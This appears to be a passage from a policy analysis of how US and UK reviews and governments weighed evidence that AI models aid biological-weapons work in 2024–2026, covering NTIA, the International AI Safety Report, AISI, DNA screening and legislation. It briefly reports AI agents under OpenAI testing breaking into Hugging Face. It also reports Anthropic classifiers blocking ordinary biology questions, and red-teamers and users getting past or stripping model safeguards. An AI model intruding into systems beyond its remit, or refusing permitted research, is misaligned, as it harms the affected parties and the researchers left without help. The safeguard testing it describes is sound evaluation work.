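Zhang and colleagues wrote that language models may be "materially lowering one of the most important historical barriers" to biological weapons, and included tacit technical knowledge in that barrier. This was a mistake, because their trial took place entirely on paper and computers and could not test practical skill. They acknowledged that the effect in a laboratory was still an open question. Commentators in 2024 had often made the opposite mistake, using work on paper to play down the danger of real attacks.

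Anthropic became more worried during 2026. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, it treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel ones, but said this was much less clear than before, and that a version without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This does not conflict with the laboratory trial, which tested older AI and people without such resources.

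Reflection came closest to repeating the pattern of 2024. It used its 20-person trial, along with question benchmarks and other tests, to support rating Beam's biological risk "Limited", which its policy defines as no material increase over comparable open-weight models. This is a claim about marginal risk, and the baseline rises as those other models improve.

Righetti's proposal for regular trials depends on a company being able to correct a mistake after release. A company that finds uplift six months later can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself. Reflection cannot do this for copies of Beam that people have already downloaded, so it needed stronger evidence before release than a company that runs its own model.

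## How official evidence reviews changed from 2024 to 2026

The problem of models that nobody can recall after release also led to one of the first official American reviews of the evidence on AI and biological weapons. It came out in July 2024, two months after an international review, and others followed. The reviews' dates let readers compare what governments heard with what studies had found by then.

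Experts wrote most of these reviews, even when a government published them. A change in wording between reviews therefore shows that experts read the evidence differently, not that any official changed their mind.

### The American review of open-weight models

President Biden's October 2023 executive order called for a study of the benefits and risks of powerful open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, carried out the study and published the *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* on 30 July 2024.

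NTIA organised the study around marginal risk. The chapter on method, *Background*, quotes more than a dozen public comments supporting this approach. They came from companies such as Meta and Microsoft and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, but also from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had warned about the biological risks of open models.

Kapoor and colleagues had compared open-weight models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. NTIA added another comparison, counting a risk from future open-weight models as marginal only if it also exceeded the risk from open-weight models already available. This is practical because no new rule can recall those models, but it raises the baseline with every release.

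If marginal risk is measured by comparing open models with closed ones, any help that both give an attacker equally does not count, however great it is. NTIA saw this problem and wrote that equally unsafe systems elsewhere do not make it wise to release an unsafe open model. It also conceded that research on released models could reveal little about future ones, and that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released".

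NTIA's chapter on weapons and cyberattacks, *Public Safety*, is much less cautious about the models then available. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, NTIA wrote that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with open sources on the internet.

NTIA offered little evidence for this statement. The footnote to it cites no trial, only a possible counterexample, AlphaFold, Google's AI system for predicting protein structures. Elsewhere in the chapter, NTIA cited RAND's trial five times but never OpenAI's, whose results tended toward the opposite conclusion. RAND's trial was small and tested only two chatbots, so it could not support a claim about every model and four kinds of weapon. A few paragraphs earlier, NTIA itself had written, citing RAND, that it "remains unclear" how the information from open models compares with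 what people can find through a search engine.

NTIA's recommendation did not depend on that claim. NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of model weights, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) called for monitoring instead. The main reason, quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), was that even if officials could perfectly predict what models would be able to do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". NTIA therefore wanted the government to build up the evidence first.

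Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists the steps NTIA had in mind. The government would measure how long open models take to catch up with the leading closed ones, develop benchmarks, and keep enough experts on staff to judge the results. If the results were worrying, it could restrict access to models or take other measures.

The plan relies on closed models to give early warning, but the warning may be short. In December 2025, UK AISI estimated, based on outside data, that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. The largest wet-lab trial began in June 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, about eight months later. By the time such a trial shows that a closed model is dangerous, an open one may have caught up. Benchmarks are faster, but high scores are harder to interpret.

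NTIA's recommendation was still defensible in July 2024. The published trials had found at most a mild effect, and open weights let outside researchers examine models they could otherwise study only on a company's terms. But waiting for evidence is riskier with open weights, because users can remove a model's safeguards. NTIA noted that researchers had done this to one version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

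Eight days after NTIA published its study, Representative Zoe Lofgren cited the same paper by Kapoor and colleagues in her letter opposing California's SB 1047. The paper therefore helped shape both a federal recommendation and the debate over a state bill.

### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support a shared scientific review of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented the interim findings of 75 experts in May 2024. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, came out in January 2025 and involved 96 experts. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a shorter update, came out that October.

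Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated experts to advise on the text, and the British government supplied the secretariat. But the writers had full discretion over the content, and the review carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government. It recommends no policies. Bengio had taken a side on policy by publicly supporting SB 1047 in August 2024, but Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, two careful sceptics, also helped write the January 2025 edition.

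| Edition | Main wording on biological weapons | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Current systems "do not present a clear current threat", but future threats are hard to rule out | A few studies of access to information, with mixed results |
| January 2025 | Recent systems have "some ability to provide instructions and troubleshooting guidance" for known weapons | Tests in which an AI system sometimes planned better than experts, and one company's higher risk rating |
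| October 2025 | AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", though the evidence is "limited and contested" | Developers' tests, a virology benchmark and the safeguards of 2025 |

In May 2024, Bengio and the other experts described the evidence more carefully than NTIA did two months later. They wrote that the few available studies did not provide "clear evidence" of uplift beyond what the internet offers, which leaves open the possibility that some uplift existed. In a footnote, they questioned whether statistical significance is a good measure of a model's risk. They also observed that nobody had established how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Both problems had come up in the dispute over OpenAI's trial.

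The interim edition also correctly noted that no study had tested whether AI helped people with practical laboratory work. Experts disagreed about how useful AI would be, but agreed that models able to interpret images and video would give better help during an experiment. Later research has supported the experts more clearly on the models' ability than on the benefit to users. By mid-2025, models were outperforming specialists on UK AISI's image-based troubleshooting questions. But in the large wet-lab trial that summer, people who uploaded more images were no more successful at growing cells.

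The January 2025 edition was the first to report a developer changing its risk assessment. One company had raised its best model's biological risk rating from "low" to "medium" after new tests of written plans. The company was presumably OpenAI, which had released its o1 model the previous autumn. In these tests, the model sometimes did better than human experts with internet access. The result is striking, but the tests compared a model with people and did not measure uplift.

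Bengio and the other experts also gave reasons for caution. A recent model's accuracy at finding errors in laboratory plans had risen from 57% to 73%, but it still left out crucial safety details. It had also scored 100% and 80% on simulations of two late stages of weapons work, but the experts could not judge how realistic those simulations were because the details were secret. Some studies counted any member of the public as a novice, others meant people with a relevant degree, and some did not define the term. Nobody had yet published a test of novices doing laboratory work with an AI model's instructions, and the experts said this left the credibility of the risk open to "substantial debate".

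Kapoor and Bommasani had also worked on the sceptical review of December 2024. Writing of the January edition of the International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December, so the two documents describe almost the same evidence. They are compatible, but the review's summary stresses that the published studies had found no significant uplift, while the report's summary stresses that a company had raised its rating.

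The January edition was already slightly out of date when it appeared. In the weeks after the writing ended, OpenAI announced early results showing that its o3 model did much better than earlier models on difficult tests of science and programming. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear this in mind when they read the risk assessments. He also said that no evidence yet confirmed or ruled out major new risks.

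Specialised biological tools, such as models that design proteins, need a different kind of test from chatbots. The same edition notes that researchers have to make the designs and test them physically, which is slow and expensive. In March 2025, the US National Academies published a report, requested by Biden's order, that distinguished what these tools can do from what they cannot. The distinction is useful to officials because a tool that helps a trained scientist design a molecule may be no use to a novice who cannot make it. Evidence about design tools therefore cannot show whether the warnings about novices and chatbots were right, although briefings on "AI and biology" often cover both.

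### The October 2025 update

By October 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all strengthened their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues accurately described these decisions as precautions. They also cited a study in which language models troubleshot virology protocols better than 94% of the experts tested. They forecast that AI "could soon assist" people in developing biological weapons, and warned that many of the studies lacked peer review or independent replication.

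The summary box at the start of the chapter on risks is less cautious, stating that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats". The main text on the next page says only that AI might soon increase the biological threat and that experts still disagree, which an official who read only the box would miss. The main text fits the evidence better, because Anthropic had found large gains in written plans but no public trial had yet shown that AI helped novices in a laboratory.

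Bengio and colleagues marked each source that came from an AI company or had mostly company authors. All five sources for their list of ways AI could help with a weapon carry this mark. Developers do see new models first, but a government that wanted a second opinion on the companies' warnings was partly getting the companies' own results, with the experts' judgment added.

Kapoor and Bommasani, who had helped write the January edition, were not in the October writing group. The new evidence is enough by itself to explain why the October group was more worried, but comparing the two texts cannot show how much of the change came from new studies and how much from new writers.

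*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second full edition, came out in February, the same month as the two large uplift trials, so its writers probably had no chance to use them. Its bibliography includes Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on the obstacles that weapons programmes face, work by Jefferson on tacit knowledge, and a statement by NTI about the risks of combining AI with the life sciences. Critics had complained in 2024 that AI safety researchers and weapons scholars rarely cited each other, but this review cited work from both groups.

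### Britain's figures on novices

The UK government published the Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025. In its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government promised "hard numbers behind a discussion often driven by speculation". Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the purpose was to cut through hype and misinformation.

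In the most important result for the debate about novices, people without expertise who used leading AI models were more likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virological procedure than people who had only the internet. Their odds were 4.7 times as high, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Transformer reported this as "almost five times more likely", a common misreading of odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, multiplying their odds by 4.7 would give a success rate of about 54% with AI, which is 2.7 times as high. If half had succeeded, the rate with AI would be about 82%, or 1.6 times as high. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 makes success almost five times as likely only when success is rare. UK AISI published neither the success rates nor the number of participants, so readers cannot tell how much AI raised the success rate.

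Transformer's article also says that AISI tested this ability in a real laboratory, but the method was more limited than that suggests. Assessors scored protocols on a ten-point scale, where anything below five lacked an essential component. AISI then had a selection of them tested in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. This is better than scoring alone, but the novices in the comparison wrote instructions and did not carry them out.

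AISI had also studied novices in the laboratory. It reported their success at hard tasks when they used a language model, but gave no figure for novices who had only the internet. It also reported that novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This could mean that the model helped, or that persistent people both asked more questions and did better work. The wet-lab trial published two months later found no link between how much novices used a model and their success at growing cells.

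These gaps would matter less if another group could repeat the studies, but AISI keeps the details of its riskiest tests secret to prevent misuse. Critics had the same difficulty with Anthropic in 2023, although AISI has no product to sell and has published more than Anthropic had then. AISI has said it aims to release more of its laboratory results.

AISI's report gives more information about the models themselves. By the end of 2025, the best models scored almost 90% higher on troubleshooting questions than experts, who scored 44%. AISI also reported that models could find the right pieces for a DNA design task in online databases, but still struggled to put the whole design together.

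AISI could also test whether the companies' new safeguards worked, which most outsiders could not do. Its specialists found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, but for two models released six months apart, the time they needed to defeat the biological safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. This is independent evidence that some developers had made misuse harder. AISI found much less progress for open-weight models.

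### How the reviews treated null results

In 2024, the early trials strongly influenced the official reviews because there was little other evidence about people. By October 2025, that influence had almost disappeared. The biological section of the update by Bengio and colleagues describes no trial that compared people with and without AI. The experts relied instead on tests of models, which had produced more alarming results than most trials of people. The section leaves out Anthropic's positive trial of 2025 as well as the null results of 2024, so the experts were not hiding reassuring evidence in particular.

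The early trials had tested models from 2023, which was a good reason to give their results less weight. But the warning from those trials against trusting users' impressions of a chatbot also applies to newer models.

The same update treats mixed evidence better in its software section. Bengio and colleagues reported that developers at several large companies completed 26% more tasks with AI, then described a smaller trial in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with it. They suggested that differences in experience, projects and tools could explain the gap. Officials would have learned from a similar paragraph on biology that AI improved written plans in one trial and made no measurable difference in others, and that none of those trials settled whether a novice could make a weapon.

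The timing of the reviews was mostly reasonable. The editions of the International AI Safety Report followed the published evidence fairly closely, except for the October summary box, which went beyond what that evidence yet supported. NTIA was more reassuring than the evidence justified. The public could not check AISI's conclusions about novices in the laboratory, because they rested on AISI's own unpublished studies.

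The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members of Congress, had not caught up with the trial evidence. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a short brief updated on 16 November, came out nine months after the two large trials but names neither of them, nor any other uplift trial. It reports that some researchers, biotechnology companies and AI companies believe people could misuse AI in biology, and that others have played down what AI can currently do in the field.

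The brief mentions uplift once, defining it as an increase in a person's knowledge or skills. The next sentence gives the opposing view that biological designs generated by AI may not work. Whether those designs work is a separate question from uplift. A chatbot could help a novice grow a known virus without designing anything, and even a good AI design could be useless to someone who cannot work in a laboratory.

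The brief also has to cover existing policies, industry standards and pending bills, so lack of space may explain some of the omissions. But the Congressional Research Service included a September 2026 report from Anthropic about people who got around the safeguards on its models, and fairly added that they were working scientists and that Anthropic did not claim they meant harm. Two sentences on the February trials would have given members of Congress the best available evidence for both sides of the argument.

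## What the White House, Congress and the British government did in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration said more than once that AI could make biological attacks easier. The White House also lost most of its biosecurity staff during those years. It issued its main new safeguard, a policy on orders of synthetic DNA, 15 months after its own deadline. The heads of rival AI companies asked Congress to make screening of these orders compulsory for everyone, but Congress had not done so by mid-November 2026. Britain announced a new laboratory with £100 million of public money.

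Staffing, spending and rules are better evidence than speeches of how seriously officials took the warnings, because they take a government more effort. They are still hard to interpret, because officials can act on biosecurity, or neglect it, for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

### What the White House promised and what it cut

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required developers to report their biological safety tests. This left in place the DNA-screening framework that the order had requested and the White House had published in April 2024. Screening means checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences and confirming that customers are legitimate. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the federal health department, the framework also covered the benchtop machines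 that make synthetic DNA.

Trump soon put this policy in doubt too. On 5 May 2025, he signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days and the rules on risky pathogen research within 120. The order's title, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", reflects a concern with laboratories. The administration had embraced the theory that the virus behind COVID-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. It therefore had a reason unrelated to AI for tightening biological rules.

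The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens. It proposed that every institution with federal research money be required to use DNA suppliers that screened properly, and that the government enforce this instead of relying on promises. It also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers, and that the government test advanced models for national security risks. In September, Trump told foreign leaders at the United Nations that he wanted to prevent disasters involving biological weapons. He presented AI as a tool that could help, and said little about it as a source of the danger.

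By then the White House had few people left to carry out such plans. At the end of Biden's term it had as many as 30 people working on biosecurity, three former officials told the Post. The team shrank rapidly after Trump returned, and at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and an Air Force doctor. The White House also removed all the staff of its pandemic office and shut a health security unit in the National Security Council. It revived the pandemic office in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa.

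The former officials spoke anonymously, and people who have lost influence may exaggerate the harm. But some of them had served both presidents, and the White House did not address questions about the staffing changes. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank in Washington, independently found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in Trump's first year, and that the administration had proposed further cuts. Because a whole team was lost while spending fell only slightly, the damage was greater to expertise at the centre of government than to the total budget.

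The cuts were part of much wider reductions in public health and science, and none of the former officials quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer connected them with doubts about AI, so it would be wrong to blame them on the null results of 2024. They affected the briefers mainly indirectly, by leaving officials with fewer specialists on staff and therefore more dependent on the people briefing them. An official who hears that a new model could help a novice make a weapon needs a specialist who can ask what the comparison group was.

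### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic on X of fear-mongering as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve a company's own interests. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about why people should be afraid of advanced AI. Sacks held Anthropic mainly responsible for a wave of state AI laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. About two weeks earlier, Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, a California AI law that Anthropic supported.

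Dario Amodei answered in a public statement a week later. He wrote that Anthropic had praised much of the AI Action Plan and would prefer one national standard to separate state laws. He denied that the company wanted to harm start-ups, which were among its most important customers, and pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

The revenue limit is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, since a company that wanted to burden small rivals with paperwork would not choose a law that exempted them. Anthropic could still gain from rules that larger competitors found awkward, or from a reputation as the responsible developer, so the limit does not settle the wider question of motive. But Sacks offered no evidence that the company had exaggerated a result, and his post did not discuss any biological study.

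The administration had made a similar biological warning in its own AI Action Plan less than three months before Sacks made his charge, so the charge does not show that it had rejected such warnings. Sacks objected to what Anthropic wanted governments to do about AI in general, and an official could agree with him and still believe everything the company had published about biology. When testimony combines a forecast with a request for regulation, opponents of the request can question the motive without addressing the forecast.

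### OpenAI as adviser and supplier

OpenAI gave the administration a similar warning about biology but offered a different remedy. It briefed the administration in summer 2025, when it expected its next models to reach High capability. That July, it also invited more than 50 government experts to its San Francisco headquarters to discuss how its systems could help with biological defence. In 2026, it held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies, according to an anonymous source cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

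OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, in April 2026. In May it started a programme that gives vetted developers and government partners access for work on pandemic preparedness. In June it published an action plan arguing that societies must build resilience faster than AI raises the risk, as Hindustan Times reported. OpenAI told the Post it wanted to give officials a special version of the model for biological defence.

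This approach suited an administration that disliked regulation, because officials could accept the warning without restricting anyone. It also created a more visible conflict of interest than Anthropic's, because a company that describes a threat and then offers a tool against it benefits if officials take the threat seriously. The description may still be accurate, and governments should consult companies with relevant expertise, as they do vaccine manufacturers. But the conflict is a good reason to have someone else check the description, which was harder for a White House that had lost its own specialists.

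Nobody has published the content of OpenAI's private briefings to officials in 2025 and 2026, so the public may never find out whether they were overconfident or too cautious. By contrast, senators received Amodei's 2023 testimony in writing, and critics could later compare it with new evidence.

### How hacking revived interest in biology

The Post dates the change in the administration's attitude to spring 2026. Officials had returned to office determined to remove obstacles to AI development. After new models proved able to break into computer networks, officials began to support the kind of government oversight of unreleased models that they had rejected. The Post found signs of more interest in biology afterwards. It cited the OpenAI briefings and an August Politico report on a new White House initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health department official.

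*How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, similarly argues that biosecurity "largely fell off" Washington's radar after the administration promised a new DNA policy. It credits two events in 2026 with reviving concern and leading more people to recognise that the risks from advanced AI, including biological ones, might not be purely theoretical. One was a ban, later lifted, on Anthropic's Fable model. The other was in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

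If these accounts are right, the most persuasive evidence for the biological warnings came from hacking. AI companies had warned about both, and an official who could not check the biological claims could reasonably ask whether the companies had been right about hacking, which was easier to observe.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that the companies are good at forecasting dangerous abilities. Suppose too that serious hacking ability has an 80% chance of appearing on time if they are good at it, and a 40% chance if they are not. If it does appear on time, the official should raise the 30% to about 46%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a correct forecast about hacking should make the official take the next forecast more seriously without accepting it outright.

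The inference from hacking to biological weapons is weaker for laboratory work, because a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself on a computer, while someone making a biological weapon has to handle living material. The largest wet-lab trial had found that chatbots gave novices no significant advantage in this work, and success at hacking does not refute that result. Experts told the Post that moving from the digital to the biological world was still a major obstacle, although companies were trying to automate laboratories. "The ultimate fears are a ways out," said Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks, who thought there was time to prepare.

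Other explanations also fit the timing. Models' biological abilities were improving during the same months, Ebola had already forced the White House to revive its pandemic office, and the DNA policy was embarrassingly late. The Post quotes no official saying that hacking changed their mind about biology, so its account of the shift on oversight is better supported than the suggestion that this shift caused the new interest in biological risk. The cybersecurity office's participation in the new initiative fits that suggestion but does not prove it.

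Much of the response took place out of public view. In August 2026, Defense One, a national security news site, reported that the White House was working with firms on secret safety measures and that lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026).

### The DNA policy arrives

The administration first replaced the rules on risky pathogen research. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes the new policy, which the National Institutes of Health announced on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late. The policy ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways and have serious consequences for society.

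AI has a small part in these rules. Wain-Hobson explains in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that research done only on a computer is generally allowed unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments involving both biology and AI. Monitoring is cheap and sensible, but it does not commit anyone to act on the group's findings.

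The DNA policy had still not appeared in August 2026, a year after it was due. Legis1, a congressional news service, reported that as of July the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether either set of rules had been replaced. A White House official told the Post that the administration was strengthening Biden's version, which the official called inadequate and technically limited despite the number of people who had worked on it.

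The White House finally issued the policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the requirements. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

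The policy is stronger than the 2024 framework in several ways, which partly supports the White House's defence. NIST will test suppliers and screening software, whereas the older system relied largely on suppliers' own statements. Benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that verified software has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, even if only one researcher was at fault.

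But better rules do not explain all of the delay. Officials will introduce the policy in stages until October 2027, more than two years after the original deadline for writing it. The policy also makes NIST's work "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but worried that NIST had too little time and no assured funding for so much work. His comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a *Science* article.

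Kevin Esvelt, whose research had contributed to the warnings of 2023, told *Science* that the policy would make misuse harder, although he found some key wording vague. The rules cover only researchers with federal funding, but he hoped the policy would persuade suppliers to screen every customer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considered screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in a pandemic whether it began with an attack, an accident or an animal.

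The policy is at most a partial victory for the people who warned about chatbots. Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, before his administration published its AI plan and more than a year before the hacking incidents. Concern about AI may have made officials stricter or quicker at the end, but they had already decided to act for other reasons.

### The June letter and the Senate bill

Congress could cover customers who receive no federal money, which the White House's policy does not do. On 29 January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the bill would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers. It would also create a place at NIST for testing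 biosecurity tools, and have the government review its biosecurity powers and fix the gaps. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, is backing the bill with Cotton. August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, have a narrower bill in the House.

Cotton introduced his bill a few weeks before the two large uplift trials appeared, so neither the large gains on paper nor the null result in the laboratory could have prompted it.

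An open letter in favour of compulsory screening followed late on 3 June. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) lists life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials among the signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed, as did David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins. The signatories also wanted suppliers to keep records so that investigators could trace orders.

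The letter described "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers that had kept biological weapons from bad actors would "meaningfully erode". Neither of the February trials contradicts this hedged forecast. The Decoder's headline, *AI can now coach amateur virologists, and top tech leaders want Congress*, presents this possibility as an existing ability. The article's evidence is that AI models outperform trained virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, which does not show that they can coach a beginner.

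The signatories called their letter "a rare moment of agreement across stakeholders that are often at odds" and asked Congress to act during its current session. By 12 November, NTI was hoping instead for a combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

Agreement among experts and companies was therefore not enough to produce a law within five months. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), a policy brief from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, names congressional gridlock as one obstacle. A lack of evidence about biological uplift was not obviously the problem, because the case for screening depends much less on that evidence than the case for SB 1047 did.

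### Why sceptics and briefers can both support screening

People who doubt that chatbots matter usually argue that information is only a small part of making a weapon and that the hard part is physical. They can support screening DNA orders because it controls access to a physical material. Representatives Lofgren and Eshoo, who considered the evidence for California's SB 1047 too weak, had proposed controls on the tools needed to make biological weapons as an alternative to the bill. People who fear chatbots can also support screening, because an attacker with excellent advice may still need to order DNA.

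Sceptics and believers in the AI threat disagree about which safeguard is more valuable, but both expect screening DNA orders to do some good. Suppose ten would-be attackers would try to order dangerous DNA over some period, and screening would stop four of them. If AI doubled the number of attackers to 20, screening would stop eight. A safeguard that only prevents chatbots from helping would stop nobody if AI added no attackers, and if AI added ten, it would stop at most the ten that AI added.

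Screening also works regardless of which model an attacker has used, including open-weight models that their developers can no longer control. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI said in July 2026 that its tests suggested leading Chinese open-weight models lacked the kinds of safeguards that leading American companies use. OpenAI competes with the companies that make those models, so an independent test would be more convincing, but checking physical orders has an advantage whether or not OpenAI is right.

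Screening is also attractive because it is, in the letter's words, one of the "least disruptive biosecurity measures available". A scientist who orders harmless DNA may have to wait for a check, but AI safeguards can block help with everyday work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its classifiers blocked many ordinary biology questions, and researchers complained. An update in August reduced these mistaken blocks by about 85%, according to Hindustan Times.

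Most of the burden falls on DNA suppliers, as ChinaTalk points out, so AI companies give up almost nothing. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than the decisions of 2025, because Altman and Amodei restricted their own products then, whereas in June 2026 they asked Congress to regulate another industry. They may well have believed what they signed, but a company that wanted to look responsible without slowing its own work could also have signed it.

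Many DNA suppliers also want the rules. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads such a company, explains that screening is expensive, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. A rival that skips it may win the order, and a law that binds everyone would remove this disadvantage. His argument doesn't depend on the existence of language models, and it gives suppliers a commercial reason to support the bill. Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks of screening policy. Sacks saw the same danger in Anthropic's proposals, though few people have accused DNA suppliers of spreading fear.

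The agreement is weaker on how well screening will work in the future. In the example above, AI changed only the number of attackers, but it might also change the share that screening catches. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI-designed versions of toxins had escaped existing screening software, and described their work to close the gap. Gammack also expects conventional screening to become less reliable, because it compares orders with known threats. Someone very worried about AI could therefore have less confidence in screening than a sceptic and still want it.

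Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for screening and helped to fund the large wet-lab trial, has admitted this weakness. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) celebrated the White House policy the day after it appeared. They also wrote that AI agents may already make many current screening methods inadequate unless those methods change, and that screening could eventually become "less robust than we previously hoped". They promised to give screening lower priority if that happened. Few others in this debate have said publicly what would make them abandon the policy they favour.

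National rules also have a geographical limit. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, so customers could look for a supplier outside American jurisdiction. It recommends that the United States and China discuss screening in their talks on AI, because neither would have to give up much. Hopkins instead suggests a commercial route, with foreign companies adopting American standards to sell to American customers.

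In August 2026, a RAND report proposed nine measures covering access to sensitive information and tools, control of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. Steph Guerra, the lead author, said that AI's biological abilities were advancing very quickly but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Eight months earlier, Brent and McKelvey had written in another RAND publication that existing models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Guerra said "most", but an official could quote RAND for either level of alarm. The practical advice depends less on which level is justified, because several of the nine measures would be useful in both cases.

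### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced its AI Biosecurity Lab in late October 2026. In the announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Great Britain*, it justified the lab on the grounds that AI can speed up the discovery of vaccines and treatments, but more capable systems also "create new biological risks and could lower barriers to harmful activity". The government stated the new risks as fact and the lower barriers as a possibility. Uplift trials test whether AI lowers those barriers, and "could" is the right word after the mixed results of 2026.

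The lab will begin by developing ways to detect biological threats earlier and to produce vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures faster. Both would be valuable in a natural pandemic, so the money could be well spent even if the government is wrong about the risk from chatbots. Hindustan Times reports that the lab also aims to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon, but the government's list of initial work does not include tests of AI models or their safeguards. The AI Security Institute remains responsible for those tests and will receive an additional £120 million.

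| Part of the British package | Amount | Source of the money or credits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Government |
| Support for the lab from OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits |
| Support for the lab from Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, with technical support |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Government |
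| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Government |

The lab and the £65 million programme described in Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* make up a £165 million national initiative. The companies are mostly contributing access to their own products. A £100 million credit for computing and model use may cost OpenAI much less than that to provide, so adding the figures together and calling the lab a £300 million investment would be misleading. The credits are still useful, particularly because both companies also promised access to models they do not offer to everyone.

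Britain has therefore gone further than the United States in building expertise inside or close to government. The lab will be an independent non-profit, modelled partly on the AI Security Institute, and will be able to recruit from industry and universities. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain had to stay "ahead of emerging threats, from cyber attacks to biological risks". He mentioned hacking and biology together, as American officials had begun to do. But the British government had been testing models for biological abilities long before the hacking incidents of 2026.

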